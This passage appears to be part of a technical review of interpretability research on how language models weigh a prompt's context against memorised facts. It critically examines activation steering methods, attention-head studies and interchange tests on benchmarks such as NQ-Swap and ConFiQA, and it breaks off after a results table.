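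CoRect corrects hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) without access to the right answer. At each step it runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, and measures how much the full prompt raises each token's log probability, averaged over the last 5 or 10 layers. It then picks a target from the tokens with the largest increases, favoring those that appear in the context and receive a lot of attention.

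It then tests each feed-forward layer. Let u be what the layer adds to the residual stream and w the target's vector in the unembedding matrix. If u · w is negative, the layer lowers the target's logit, and CoRect changes its output to

u ← u − α · (u · w / ‖w‖²) · w

At α = 1, which worked best on Natural Questions, this removes exactly the part of the output that opposes the target.

On NQ-Swap, CoRect raised exact-match scores from 60.7% to 79.3% for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, from 70.5% to 80.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 44.5% to 70.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 49.3% to 76.5% for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. Scores on unaltered Natural Questions also rose by 2.5 to 10 points. The correction works better than printing the target token, which produced errors such as "Ciff Richard" for "Cliff Richard".

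These gains don't establish that the method has found layers that store the competing fact. The test u · w < 0 depends only on the target, whereas the model's choice depends on differences between logits. A layer that lowers "London" and "Warsaw" equally would count as suppressing "London", although it doesn't affect which of the two the model prefers. The flagged layers included more than 70% of those that causal tracing, an established test, found to be harmful. But causal tracing restores the whole residual stream at a layer, so it doesn't isolate the feed-forward step. A test that flags most layers would also recover most of the harmful ones.

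Ma and colleagues assume, as an approximation, that whatever a layer adds passes unchanged to the end of the network. Under that assumption, CoRect's combined corrections only raise the target's logit by a certain amount, and adding the same amount at the output would work equally well. They did not run that comparison, so much of CoRect's success could come from choosing a good target, which it does by contrasting two runs, much as CAD does.

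### Rival parts or shared parts?

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for separate components. The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen components in Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B with outputs from a corrupted prompt to see which ones an answer depended on. When the models answered from a passage, disrupting about ten attention heads reduced the answer's average probability to below 0.05. When they answered from memory, a comparable effect required disrupting more than 30 heads, and the feed-forward layers mattered more. The most important components in the two cases overlapped little.

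However, the memory prompts contained no rival answer, because the researchers had replaced the answer in the passage with a punctuation mark. The result shows that looking up an answer and recalling one depend mostly on different components when each happens alone. It doesn't show what those components do when both answers are available, which is when Li and colleagues saw heads reverse.

Those reversals do not prove that a head carries both signals. A head that always lowers the logit of a word it reads in the prompt will favor the memorized answer when the prompt is false and hurt it when the prompt is true, as the heads in GPT-2 did. The second head in the two-layer model, by contrast, retrieves both answers itself. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases just by removing a head and recording the change in the answer. They would also need to check what the head reads and which logits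 it changes in each kind of prompt.

The evidence so far best fits the view that some components specialise in operations such as copying, suppressing copies or recalling facts about places, but that these operations don't correspond neatly to "context" and "memory". This would explain why some heads matter for one subject or prompt format but not another, and why IRCAN damages arithmetic.

Model size does not explain why the heads looked so much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B than in Pythia-6.9B, since the two models are nearly the same size. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads specialise more by subject as models get larger, but they compared only GPT-2 small with Pythia-6.9B, which also differ in design and training data. Heads that switch between promoting the memorized answer and promoting the answer given in context occur in a model as small as Gemma-2B.

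Training is a better candidate explanation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on far more text than Pythia's developers used, and there are signs that training changes where the relevant components are. Shi, Jin and colleagues found context-related neurons more concentrated in the top layers of LLaMA-3-8B than in the less heavily trained LLaMA-2 models, and they report a similar shift between earlier and later checkpoints of a single model, Amber. Nobody has yet made these comparisons for attention heads.

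Much of the difference probably comes from how the heads were chosen. Dotsinski and colleagues chose heads by their direct contribution to the logits and found none in Llama 3.1 8B that could change many answers. JuICE chose heads by the effect of scaling them, and in the closely related Llama-3-8B, scaling at most 20 of the 1,024 heads was enough to reverse most answers. Even the single-run version raised the rate of memorised answers against a false sentence from 11.0% to 77.4%. Influential heads therefore exist in this generation of models, but they may act mainly through later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, about half of each answer's logit appeared only in the final layer, and Basu and colleagues found that disrupting the final feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B alone was almost enough to remove an answer taken from the passage. A score based on each head's direct contribution misses any effect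 that passes through that layer.

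## How does activation steering turn reliance on the context up or down?

Attention heads, neurons and feed-forward layers all affect whether a model relies on the context or on memory, but the ones that matter change with the prompt and the model. Activation steering avoids most of the search for them by editing the residual stream, to which every component adds its output. This edit can shift the model towards either the context or memory.

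### The basic recipe

Researchers start with two sets of prompts, A and B, chosen so that the model relies more on the context in A. They run the model on both sets and record the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one position, usually the last token of the prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average of h over A − average of h over B

When the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

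h′ = h + α · v

A positive α pushes the model towards the context and a negative α towards memory. Later layers work from the altered vector. The addition takes almost no computation and, unlike context-aware decoding (CAD), needs no second run of the model. Some methods alter the vector at every token the model generates, while others, including that of Lou and colleagues, alter it only at the last token of the prompt.

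Suppose the residual stream held just two values. The average vector is (4, 3) when the model follows the context and (2, 2) when it answers from memory, so v is (2, 1). A new prompt includes the premise that the capital of Poland is London and produces h = (1, 4). If later layers give "London" only when the first value is above 2, the unsteered model answers "Warsaw". Adding v with α = 1 changes h to (3, 5), and the model answers "London", as it would with any α above 0.5.

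The second value also rose, from 4 to 5, although it did not affect the choice. It might track the prompt's length or subject. The steering vector contains every average difference between A and B, including those the researchers did not intend, so what it can represent depends on how the two sets differ. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a direction that fits the data used to find it may not work on a new topic or model.

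*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) reports a case in which the wrong comparison reversed the effect of steering vectors made from notes about a user's dislikes. When set B lacked the note, steering made replies lean towards the disliked thing, probably because the note also made that topic more likely to come up. Replies avoided it only when set B contained the opposite preference.

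### Same passage, opposite instructions

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, built their contrast from pairs of prompts that differ only in their instructions. Both prompts contain the same question and the same false passage, such as one that says London is the capital of France. One prompt tells the model to listen only to the context, and the other tells it to ignore the context. Pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both prompts correctly, in this case with "London" and then "Paris". A model that always followed the context would score zero.

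They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 2,000 examples until it did the task well, then looked for the layers that determine the choice. They saved the outputs of the attention steps at the last token of one prompt and inserted some of them into a run on the paired prompt. After each swap, they decoded the residual stream at every layer to see which answer the model favoured. The search first finds a continuous block of layers whose outputs promote the other prompt's answer, then adds any later layers that suppress it. This takes far fewer runs than testing every combination of layers.

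Swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 reversed the model's choice between the context and its memory, in both directions. Yet the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. In another test, the two prompts had the same instruction but different answers, and neither context answers nor memorized answers transferred well unless the swap included layer 24. The model therefore seems to choose a source first and retrieve the answer afterwards.

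The researchers then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that carried the choice. They did not subtract averages. They started with a vector u of length 1 and replaced only the part of h that lies along it with the corresponding part from the partner prompt:

h′ = h − (u · h) · u + (u · h_partner) · u

They adjusted u by gradient descent until this swap made the model give the partner's answer. After that they no longer needed a partner, and set the value along u to a constant c:

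h′ = h − (u · h) · u + c · u

with c = 6 for the context and c = −6 for memory. Adding α · v moves every prompt by the same amount, whereas this edit gives every prompt the same value along u. In the two-value example, if u is (1, 0), it turns both (1, 4) and (3, 4) into (6, 4) and leaves the second value alone.

To test the direction, Minder and colleagues deleted the instruction from the prompt and steered instead. The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction and no steering. The same direction, u, also worked in versions of Llama that they had not fine-tuned. The ordinary Instruct model reached 73%, well above its score with the written instruction. The base model scored 0% with no examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it did better under steering than the fine-tuned model had. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and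 Mistral 7B.

The passage and question are identical within each pair, so differences in topic, length or plausibility can't affect the direction u. But the researchers trained u only on pairs where the model had followed both instructions, so u could represent the instruction, compliance with it, or both. This training also doesn't establish whether a model uses u when it has no instruction about which source to follow.

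The task also has only two outcomes, so a single number is enough to encode the choice. Other tasks draw on both memory and the context. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) fitted a direction for each, using the explanations that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for its answers. When the model had the most context, both directions were strongly active, so relying more on the context did not mean relying less on memory.

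On arithmetic problems, both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the context stated the final answer, which the model could copy, than when it changed only one step of the calculation and the model had to reason from that premise. For example, one prompt states that 5 = 9 and asks for (5 + 1)/2, so the answer is 3 from memory and 5 from the context.

### Same kind of prompt, different behaviour

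SpARE, the method in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), contrasts two sets of questions, sorted by how the model answered them. Each question came with a passage that contradicted what the model had memorised, and the model was not told which source to use. Set A contains the questions where it gave the passage's answer, and set B contains those where it gave the memorised answer.

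They also did not subtract the raw averages. Each value in the residual stream takes part in representing many things, so changing it for one purpose disturbs others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns to rewrite the vector as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is a fixed vector for feature i, zᵢ is its strength, which is never negative, and b is a constant. One published SAE for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 features, more than 30 times the number of values in the residual stream. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single thing, which would allow precise edits.

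SpARE measures how much information each feature's strength gives about which source the model used (their mutual information) and keeps the highest-scoring features. It labels a feature "context" if its average strength is higher in set A and "memory" if it is higher in set B. For Gemma-2-9B, SpARE kept less than 0.05% of the features in the six edited layers.

To move the model towards the context, the method tops up each context feature to its typical strength cᵢ in set A, and removes each memory feature up to its typical strength mᵢ in set B:

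h′ = h + α · [ Σ max(cᵢ − zᵢ, 0) · fᵢ − Σ min(zᵢ, mᵢ) · fᵢ ]

The first sum runs over context features and the second over memory features. If a context feature typically has strength 4 and currently has strength 1, the method adds 3; if it is already at 5, the method adds nothing. The edit therefore varies with the prompt. When the researchers instead added and removed fixed amounts, steering had almost no effect. Swapping the two groups of features moves the model towards memory.

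The table gives exact-match percentages before and after steering, first for steering toward the passage's answer and then for steering toward the memorised one.

| Model | NQ-Swap, to context | NQ-Swap, to memory | MacNoise, to context | MacNoise, to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.7 → 77.7 | 26.6 → 47.5 | 69.4 → 92.2 | 19.0 → 30.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.7 → 69.3 | 22.2 → 43.8 | 62.4 → 87.3 | 22.4 → 35.4 |
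| Gemma-2-9B | 46.0 → 73.8 | 26.3 → 44.1 | 59.3 → 88.0 | 17.1 → 35.5 |

SpARE worked in both directions, though steering toward memory left most answers on MacNoise unchanged or wrong. A much simpler method, starting the prompt with three worked examples that followed false passages, came close to SpARE on NQ-Swap, where Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% without steering. The same method lowered the model's score on MacNoise to 51.8%.

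Removing features without adding any brought the score to zero for both answers. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method removes the original behaviour effectively. But if the features only decided between two sources, removing one group should not leave the model unable to give either answer. Either these features also affect other parts of the model's behaviour, or the removal was too strong. Adding features without removing any was also worse than no edit.

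The two sets also contain different questions. Models may be more likely to answer from memory when asked for the capital of a well-known country, as Yu and colleagues found. A feature that tracks how familiar a subject is could therefore score highly in SpARE without influencing whether the model follows the context or its memory. Mutual information measures only correlation, so it cannot rule this out.

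### From many features to a few

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the features one at a time in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, some single features changed more answers than SpARE's whole selection did. Many of the others had little effect, including some with the highest mutual information.

Their method, KPI, starts from the same behavioural contrast but also tests what each feature does:

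1. In each of a range of layers, it takes the ten context features with the highest mutual information.
2. It strengthens each one separately on ten example prompts and records which five features rise most in that layer and in each later one.
3. It ranks features by how many others raise them.
4. It tests the top-ranked features singly on 200 questions to find the layer with the most effective one, then steers with the top-ranked features from that layer and the layers before it.

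The final selections had 8 to 15 features in total. KPI adds their vectors at a fixed strength and removes nothing. Building the rankings for Gemma-2-9B took about four hours on one GPU.

Zhang and colleagues tested only questions on which the unsteered model had ignored the passage, so the unsteered model scored close to zero. Averaged over three models and two datasets, the steered models gave the passage's answer 66.8% of the time with KPI and 56.7% with SpARE. The 18% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and equals ten percentage points. More than half of it comes from Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise, where KPI scored 75.8% and SpARE 43.0%. The researchers attribute that gap to a poor choice of layers for SpARE.

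KPI also reduced accuracy less than SpARE did. On questions with no conflict, which the unsteered models answered almost perfectly, accuracy stayed between 95% and 99% under KPI but fell to between 77% and 95% under SpARE. Both methods lowered accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With KPI, Llama-3-8B dropped from 38.2% to between 33.0% and 35.7%, depending on which dataset supplied the features, and Gemma-2-9B dropped by one or two points. With SpARE, Gemma-2-9B dropped by seven to ten points.

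The researchers also ran a harder test on FaithEval, where entire passages are written to support a false answer, whereas NQ-Swap only replaces a name. They kept the features and strengths they had chosen on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. Each pair in the table gives the result with the NQ-Swap settings first, then with the MacNoise settings.

| Model | Unsteered | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.7 | 22.4 / 20.0 | 58.1 / 61.2 |
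| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 13.1 / 11.1 | 60.9 / 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.0 | 50.6 / 60.4 | 60.5 / 61.4 |

SpARE lowered the score in five of the six cases, while KPI raised it in all six. Steering strength may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran SpARE with α set to 2 or 3, which subtracts two or three times as much of a feature as the prompt contains and so exceeds the limits built into the formula.

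KPI's strongest feature for Gemma-2-9B, in layer 28, made the next layers' attention heads attend more to the answer's words in the passage, so steering can work partly by changing what later layers attend to. Features in neighbouring layers pointed in much the same direction, and adding the layer-28 vector at earlier layers worked about as well. This similarity makes the rankings harder to interpret, because the residual stream carries any addition forward, and strengthening an early feature also raises a later one that points the same way. Much of KPI's success may come from adding one broad direction at several layers, which would make it quite similar to an ordinary steering vector.

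### With and without the passage

*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) uses the basic recipe almost unchanged. Set A contains an instruction to answer from the passage, the passage and the question, while Set B contains only the question. The method averages the difference in activations over 1,501 examples from NQ-Swap, with 20 wordings of the instruction. It then adds twice that average at one middle layer for every token the model generates.

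The presence of the context and the instruction defines this direction. CAD makes a similar comparison separately for each question, so it can favour a particular word such as "London". Averaging over many questions mostly removes such details and leaves what the prompts in set A have in common, such as having a passage, being longer and containing an instruction to use the passage. The vector can make a model rely more on whatever passage it has, but it cannot supply the answer.

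Anand and colleagues separated the two parts of the contrast with Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Swap. The unsteered model gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time. A vector from the passage alone raised this to 67.0%, one from the instruction alone to 64.0%, and the combined vector to 75.4%. They conclude that contrasting both at once is critical. But the combined vector is by definition the sum of the other two:

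h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question) = [h(instruction, passage, question) − h(passage, question)] + [h(passage, question) − h(question)]

Some of its advantage may therefore come from stronger steering rather than a better direction. Another vector came from a behavioural contrast between prompts that listed both answers as options and differed only in which answer's letter came at the end. It reached 69.5%.

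The main test was ConFiQA, a set of questions paired with false passages. Some questions take one step to answer, and others take several, with false facts at one or more steps. One multi-step question asks for the official language of Batman's country of origin, and its passage states that Batman comes from France and that France's official language is Irish. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B contradicted the passage and said the language is French, but with steering it answered Irish.

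The researchers compared steering with a prompt that attributes the passage to a speaker called Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. These are the percentages of replies that gave the passage's answer:

| Model | Questions | Neither | Steering | Bob prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One step | 35.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| | Several steps, one false fact | 30.2 | 54.5 | 36.9 | 48.9 |
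| | Several steps, several false facts | 12.5 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B | One step | 58.9 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 75.1 |
| | Several steps, one false fact | 29.3 | 40.5 | 42.0 | 51.4 |
| | Several steps, several false facts | 19.7 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | One step | 47.3 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 74.7 |
| | Several steps, one false fact | 37.1 | 47.3 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| | Several steps, several false facts | 28.8 | 40.9 | 50.6 | 53.4 |

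Anand and colleagues describe steering and prompting as complementary, and combining them beat either one alone in seven of the nine rows. In the other two, adding the prompt to a steered Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by about five points. On the 70-billion-parameter model, prompting worked better than steering on multi-step questions, and adding steering to the prompt raised the score by only about three points.

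The gains on those questions are not clear evidence of better reasoning, because in the Batman example the passage states the final answer outright and the steered model repeated that sentence. Not all of the gain came from overriding memory. On questions with several false facts, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that matched neither answer fell from roughly 70% to 36%, while the share with the memorised answer fell only from 17% to 10%. Some of the unmatched replies may have rejected the passage without giving the expected answer.

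Stronger steering eventually damaged the text. With Llama-3.1-8B on the one-step questions, the results at different values of α were:

| α | Passage's answer (%) | Replies with marked repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 24.3 | 52.9 |

The researchers chose α = 2 for this reason. Their measure counts words and short phrases that the model immediately repeats, so it detects loops but not missing or irrelevant content. Steering at this strength also cut the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's replies from 31 tokens to 16, probably in part because the model dropped objections such as the one about French. The shorter replies also explain why the steered model finished in 1.25 seconds, compared with 1.91 for the unsteered model.

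### A trained gate in place of a fixed direction

ContextFocus steers the model towards the context on every question. *TASK Memory* (2026) criticises using this approach in AI agents that keep notes from earlier work, because a note that helps with one question may be irrelevant to the next. Applying the same steering every time can then replace errors from the model's memory with errors from irrelevant notes. The paper proposes choosing, for each note and question, between a vector that makes the model adopt the note and one that discourages it from doing so.

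*SHIFT* (2026) goes further and trains a small gate to adjust the edit at every token. Its developers later renamed it, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, describe the current version. Although the original title calls the method activation steering, it adds no steering vector. It scales what each feed-forward layer writes to the residual stream:

h′ = h + g · FeedForward(h), with g = 2 · σ(w · h + b)

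Since σ lies between 0 and 1, g lies between 0 and 2. A value below 1 weakens the layer's contribution, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Training starts with w and b at zero, which makes g equal to 1 and leaves the model unchanged. Each layer has its own w and b, which adds about 131,000 trained parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, less than 0.01% of the model's size. The original weights stay frozen.

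Unlike the simple difference of averages, this method requires training. Li, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and the gates are adjusted to make the higher-scoring replies more likely. A reply earns points for using the required format and for matching the right answer. In about half of the training questions, the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true. The reward, rather than a contrast between prompts, determines what the gates do, and it favours whichever source is correct.

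The results follow from that choice. The researchers split Qwen3-8B's test questions by whether the model's memory or the passage was right. Where memory was right and the passage was wrong, the gates raised scores on six question-answering sets by 8 to 14 points, for example from 42.8 to 51.9 on Natural Questions. Where the passage was right and memory was wrong, scores changed by less than 1.3 points on every set. In these tests, the method mainly made Qwen3-8B better at answering from memory when the passage was wrong, which is the opposite of following a stated premise. However, it also raised the model's score on ConFiQA, by 1.4 points on one-step questions and 9.0 points on questions with several steps and one false fact.

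The wrong passages are also easier to recognise than planted falsehoods. The researchers retrieved passages on a similar subject that did not contain the model's answer. Such a passage may not contradict that answer or even address the question. The gates could therefore learn to discount passages that contain no answer without learning to tell true passages from false ones.

Some of the improvement also came from format. On three of the sets, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 without the gates and 69.1 with them. When the researchers rewarded only the required format, the average still rose to 65.2, which was more than half of the gain. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 75.1 to 75.9 on average across all six sets. The gates did little damage to general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores by 0.1 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-1.7B.

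## Do steering directions show how an unedited model chooses its source?

A steering vector can make a model follow the context even if the model never uses that direction itself. Suppose later layers add two values in the residual stream and answer "London" if the total is above 3. Ordinary prompts change only the first value and leave the second at zero. Adding 5 to the second value would usually make the model answer "London", but it would not show how the unedited model chooses between a stated premise and a memorized fact.

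A better test uses two prompts for which the unedited model chooses different sources. Researchers can copy one part of the activations from one prompt to the other and measure how much of the difference in the answers this reproduces.

### One false claim, two levels of authority

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) builds such pairs by varying how firmly a prompt states a false claim. One prompt contains the sentence "The grass is definitely purple", and its partner mentions "an unverified rumor" that the grass is purple. Both then ask what colour the grass is, and the model's answer is whichever of 12 colours has the highest logit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed the context on 90% of the firmly worded prompts and 14% of the rumour prompts.

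To find a direction for authority, the researchers used prompts in which the claim was true, so context and memory agreed. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for the two wordings. The right answer is the same under both wordings, so the direction can't simply encode a switch from one colour to another.

Adding four times this vector at one layer of the Qwen model raised context-following on the rumours from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the vector on the firmly worded prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. The colour named in the context gained more than any of the other 11 colours on 76% of prompts, so the vector does not just favour one colour. In a separate run at three times its natural size, the vector raised the logit of the context's answer by 6.0 on average and lowered that of the memorised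 answer by 8.2.

These results show that the direction can control the choice, but they hint that the model uses more than this direction. The edit was four times as large as the average difference between the two wordings, yet it raised context-following less than changing the wording did. The word "definitely" must therefore work partly through other directions, other layers or earlier positions in the prompt.

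### The interchange test

Shih and colleagues then swapped naturally occurring values between paired prompts instead of steering. Like Minder and colleagues, they replaced a prompt's value along the direction with its partner's and left the rest of its activation unchanged.

If the authority direction is (1, 0), the firm prompt's activation is (5, 2) and the rumour's is (1, 4), then the swap changes the rumour's activation to (5, 4). The new value along the direction is no larger than what the model produces by itself. The researchers also made the opposite swap, giving firm prompts the value from the rumours. They repeated each swap at eight layers in the middle and later parts of the network, because a swap at a single layer had less effect.

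Their score, gap closure, adds the effects of the two swaps:

gap closure = (rise on rumours + fall on firm prompts) / original gap

Suppose a model follows the context on 90% of firm prompts and 10% of rumours, a gap of 80 points. If one swap raises the rate on rumours to 34% and the other lowers the rate on firm prompts to 62%, the changes are 24 and 28 points, and the gap closure is 52/80, or 65%. But neither swap has moved the rate much more than a third of the way. Because the score counts both changes, a pair of swaps that completely exchanged the two rates would score 200%. The average effect of a single swap is half the gap closure:

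| Model | Gap closure (%) | Average effect of one swap (% of gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 28 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30 | 15 |

According to the paper's abstract, the swaps reproduce 30–68% of the shift that authority causes, about twice what a typical swap achieved. Even so, a third of the full shift is a lot for one direction out of several thousand, and the swaps are better evidence than steering that the unedited model uses this direction.

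The evidence is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama and OLMo. Swapping activations along purely random directions did almost nothing, but this is a weak test because activations hardly vary along most directions. The researchers also tried random directions weighted towards those along which activations vary most. In Qwen, the authority direction had seven times the effect of the best of these. In Llama it had only 1.2 times the effect, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. Swapping along almost any direction with enough natural variation may therefore change some answers in Llama and OLMo.

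### How a swap can mislead

A swap can mislead even when it uses natural values. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a small network as an example. For an input x, its three internal values are x, 0 and x. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

The inputs 1 and 5 produce the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second values changes the first input's state to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the second input. The swap uses variation in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second value, which is normally dormant. The direction therefore only appears to be where the network stores x.

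The authority direction is less prone to this problem than a direction trained to change the answer, because it is an average difference between real activations. In the small network that difference is (4, 0, 4), so adding it doesn't change the dormant value.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) measured how much difference the training makes by comparing swaps along learned directions with swaps of the whole activation vector, which involve no learning. In six small models, they trained directions so that a swap would produce the other prompt's answer. At 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, swapping along one learned direction moved the answer significantly further than swapping the whole vector.

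Swapping only the part of a vector along a learned direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector if the rest of the vector has the opposite effect. For example, if swapping the whole vector raises an answer's lead by 1 logit and swapping along the learned direction raises it by 3, then swapping the rest must lower it by about 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects add up in this way when the changes are small. Training that rewards a larger effect favors such directions. When the researchers instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared. Directions computed as differences between averages, which need no training, had 0.88 times the effect of the whole vector when effects were summed across most of the tasks.

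Minder and colleagues trained their direction for choosing between context and memory in this riskier way, adjusting it until the swap produced the partner's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied tasks such as grammatical agreement and film reviews rather than knowledge conflicts, so they did not show that this direction's effect is inflated. But its strong effect is weaker evidence about the unedited model than it seems. Comparing that effect with the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same layer would help show whether it is inflated.

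### Does the direction work elsewhere?

If models had one general setting for how much to trust the context, a direction found with questions about colours should work for other questions. Shih and colleagues tested this with questions about what objects are made of, again in Qwen2.5-7B. A direction learned from the material questions closed 57% of the authority gap on them. The colour direction closed only 9%, compared with 4% for the strongest control. In the opposite test, the colour direction closed 74% of the gap on colour questions and the material direction closed 21%. (These figures also add the effects of two swaps, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

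The values along the directions carried over from colour prompts to material questions much better than the directions themselves. When the researchers kept the material direction but set the amount of authority along it with values from colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap. Deliberately mismatching high and low authority reduced this to 8%. However, each colour prompt supplied only one number per layer, and average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The colour prompts therefore contributed little more than whether the number was high or low, and the material questions still had to supply the direction.

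Adding dimensions to the authority direction increased the share of the gap that a swap reproduced. On colour questions about 24 new subjects, a swap along the original direction reproduced 33% of the gap. This rose to 69% with a second dimension and 84% with four. These percentages are averages over the two swaps, so 100% would be a complete exchange.

This does not show that authority occupies several dimensions. When the researchers shuffled the authority labels before choosing the dimensions, the shuffled version did at least as well in all 99 trials with two dimensions and in 66 of 99 with four. The extra dimensions came from differences between conflicting prompts. Those differences vary with the two colours involved, such as purple and green, so the dimensions may have carried information about the answer the model was about to give to the other prompt. Copying that information across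 would change the choice whether or not the model uses it to represent authority.

The gap between how well a direction separated prompts and how much it affected the model's choice was largest on questions about states and countries. A direction learned from one set correctly ranked a random pair of high-authority and low-authority prompts from the other at least 99.5% of the time. Yet swapping values along it at a single layer had almost no effect on the choice at any of Qwen's 28 layers, with a maximum of 0.038. Repeated swaps might have a larger effect. They had worked better on colours, but the researchers did not try them on these questions.

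Even without a swap, redundant text in the prompt weakened the effect of authority on context-following. Shih and colleagues added statements that identified each entity with itself and told the model to write each answer unchanged. The effect fell from 45 to 12 points for one set of questions and from 49 to 6.5 for the other. The authority direction still distinguished the prompts almost perfectly, so the model still represented the difference but acted on it much less.

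Far simpler models can also encode information that they hardly use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that three quantities were readable from the activations of models trained to match brackets. Removing the directions for two of them, depth and distance, hardly affected performance, whereas blocking attention to the next bracket to be closed ruined it.

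### Changing an answer or changing the premise

Even if the model does use a direction, that direction could either change the information from which later layers compute or just make one answer more likely. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task that separates these two effects.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. Without changing the text, they edited the activation at a written state to represent the opposite bit. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed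 to match, so the edit had changed the state the model computed from rather than just supplying an answer.

Ordinary steering vectors failed a weaker test. The researchers took vectors built from the outputs of attention heads, one for converting verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and one for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Steering was meant to restore the task when the worked examples in the prompt had scrambled answers. If it did so by recreating the model's normal activation, copying the activation from a prompt with correct examples should also have worked.

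Copying the activations at the same single layer had almost no effect, less than 2% of the effect of copying them at that layer and every later one. The steering vectors achieved 54% of the multi-layer effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. At natural size, they also achieved less than 2%. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length, including one made for another task, worked at least as well as the steering vector made for verbs.

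Shih and colleagues chose two tasks and layers where steering worked well, and neither task involved a knowledge conflict. A model may also spread the relevant information over several positions, and copying only at the last token would miss this. The authority vector was three or four times the natural difference, which is far less extreme than the vectors Shih and colleagues used.

The same reasoning suggests a test for methods that make models follow a premise. If a steered model computes from the premise that the capital of Poland is London, it should answer "the Thames" when asked which river runs through Poland's capital, and an airport such as Heathrow when asked where to fly into the city. If steering only makes words from the prompt more likely, the model may answer "London" to both questions.

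### Is memory bypassed or suppressed?

A successful edit also doesn't show what happens to the memorised answer when the model follows the context instead. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) argue that the context pushes the model's activations sideways, bypassing the memorised answer without suppressing it. They conclude that the model only simulates accepting the new claim.

They took 300 questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and added several kinds of false context, such as a supposed new discovery. This gave 1,500 trials for Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They kept only the cases in which the model was right without the context and switched to the wrong answer with it. They subtracted the residual-stream vector without the context from the one with it and called the difference the interference vector.

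The first hypothesis was that the context lengthens the residual stream vector. These models rescale that vector to a standard length before computing the logits, so adding a large component for a wrong answer would shrink the component for the right one. If so, the ratio of the vector's length without the context to its length with the context should be below 1. Only Llama showed this effect, and it was small.

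To test the second hypothesis, which concerned direction, Zhang and Lin calculated the cosine between the interference vector and the right answer's vector in the unembedding matrix. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Zhang and Lin treated values near −1 as the sign of direct suppression.

| Model | Length ratio | Cosine | Typical spread for random vectors |
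|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.01 | −0.115 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 | 0.016 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 | 0.016 |

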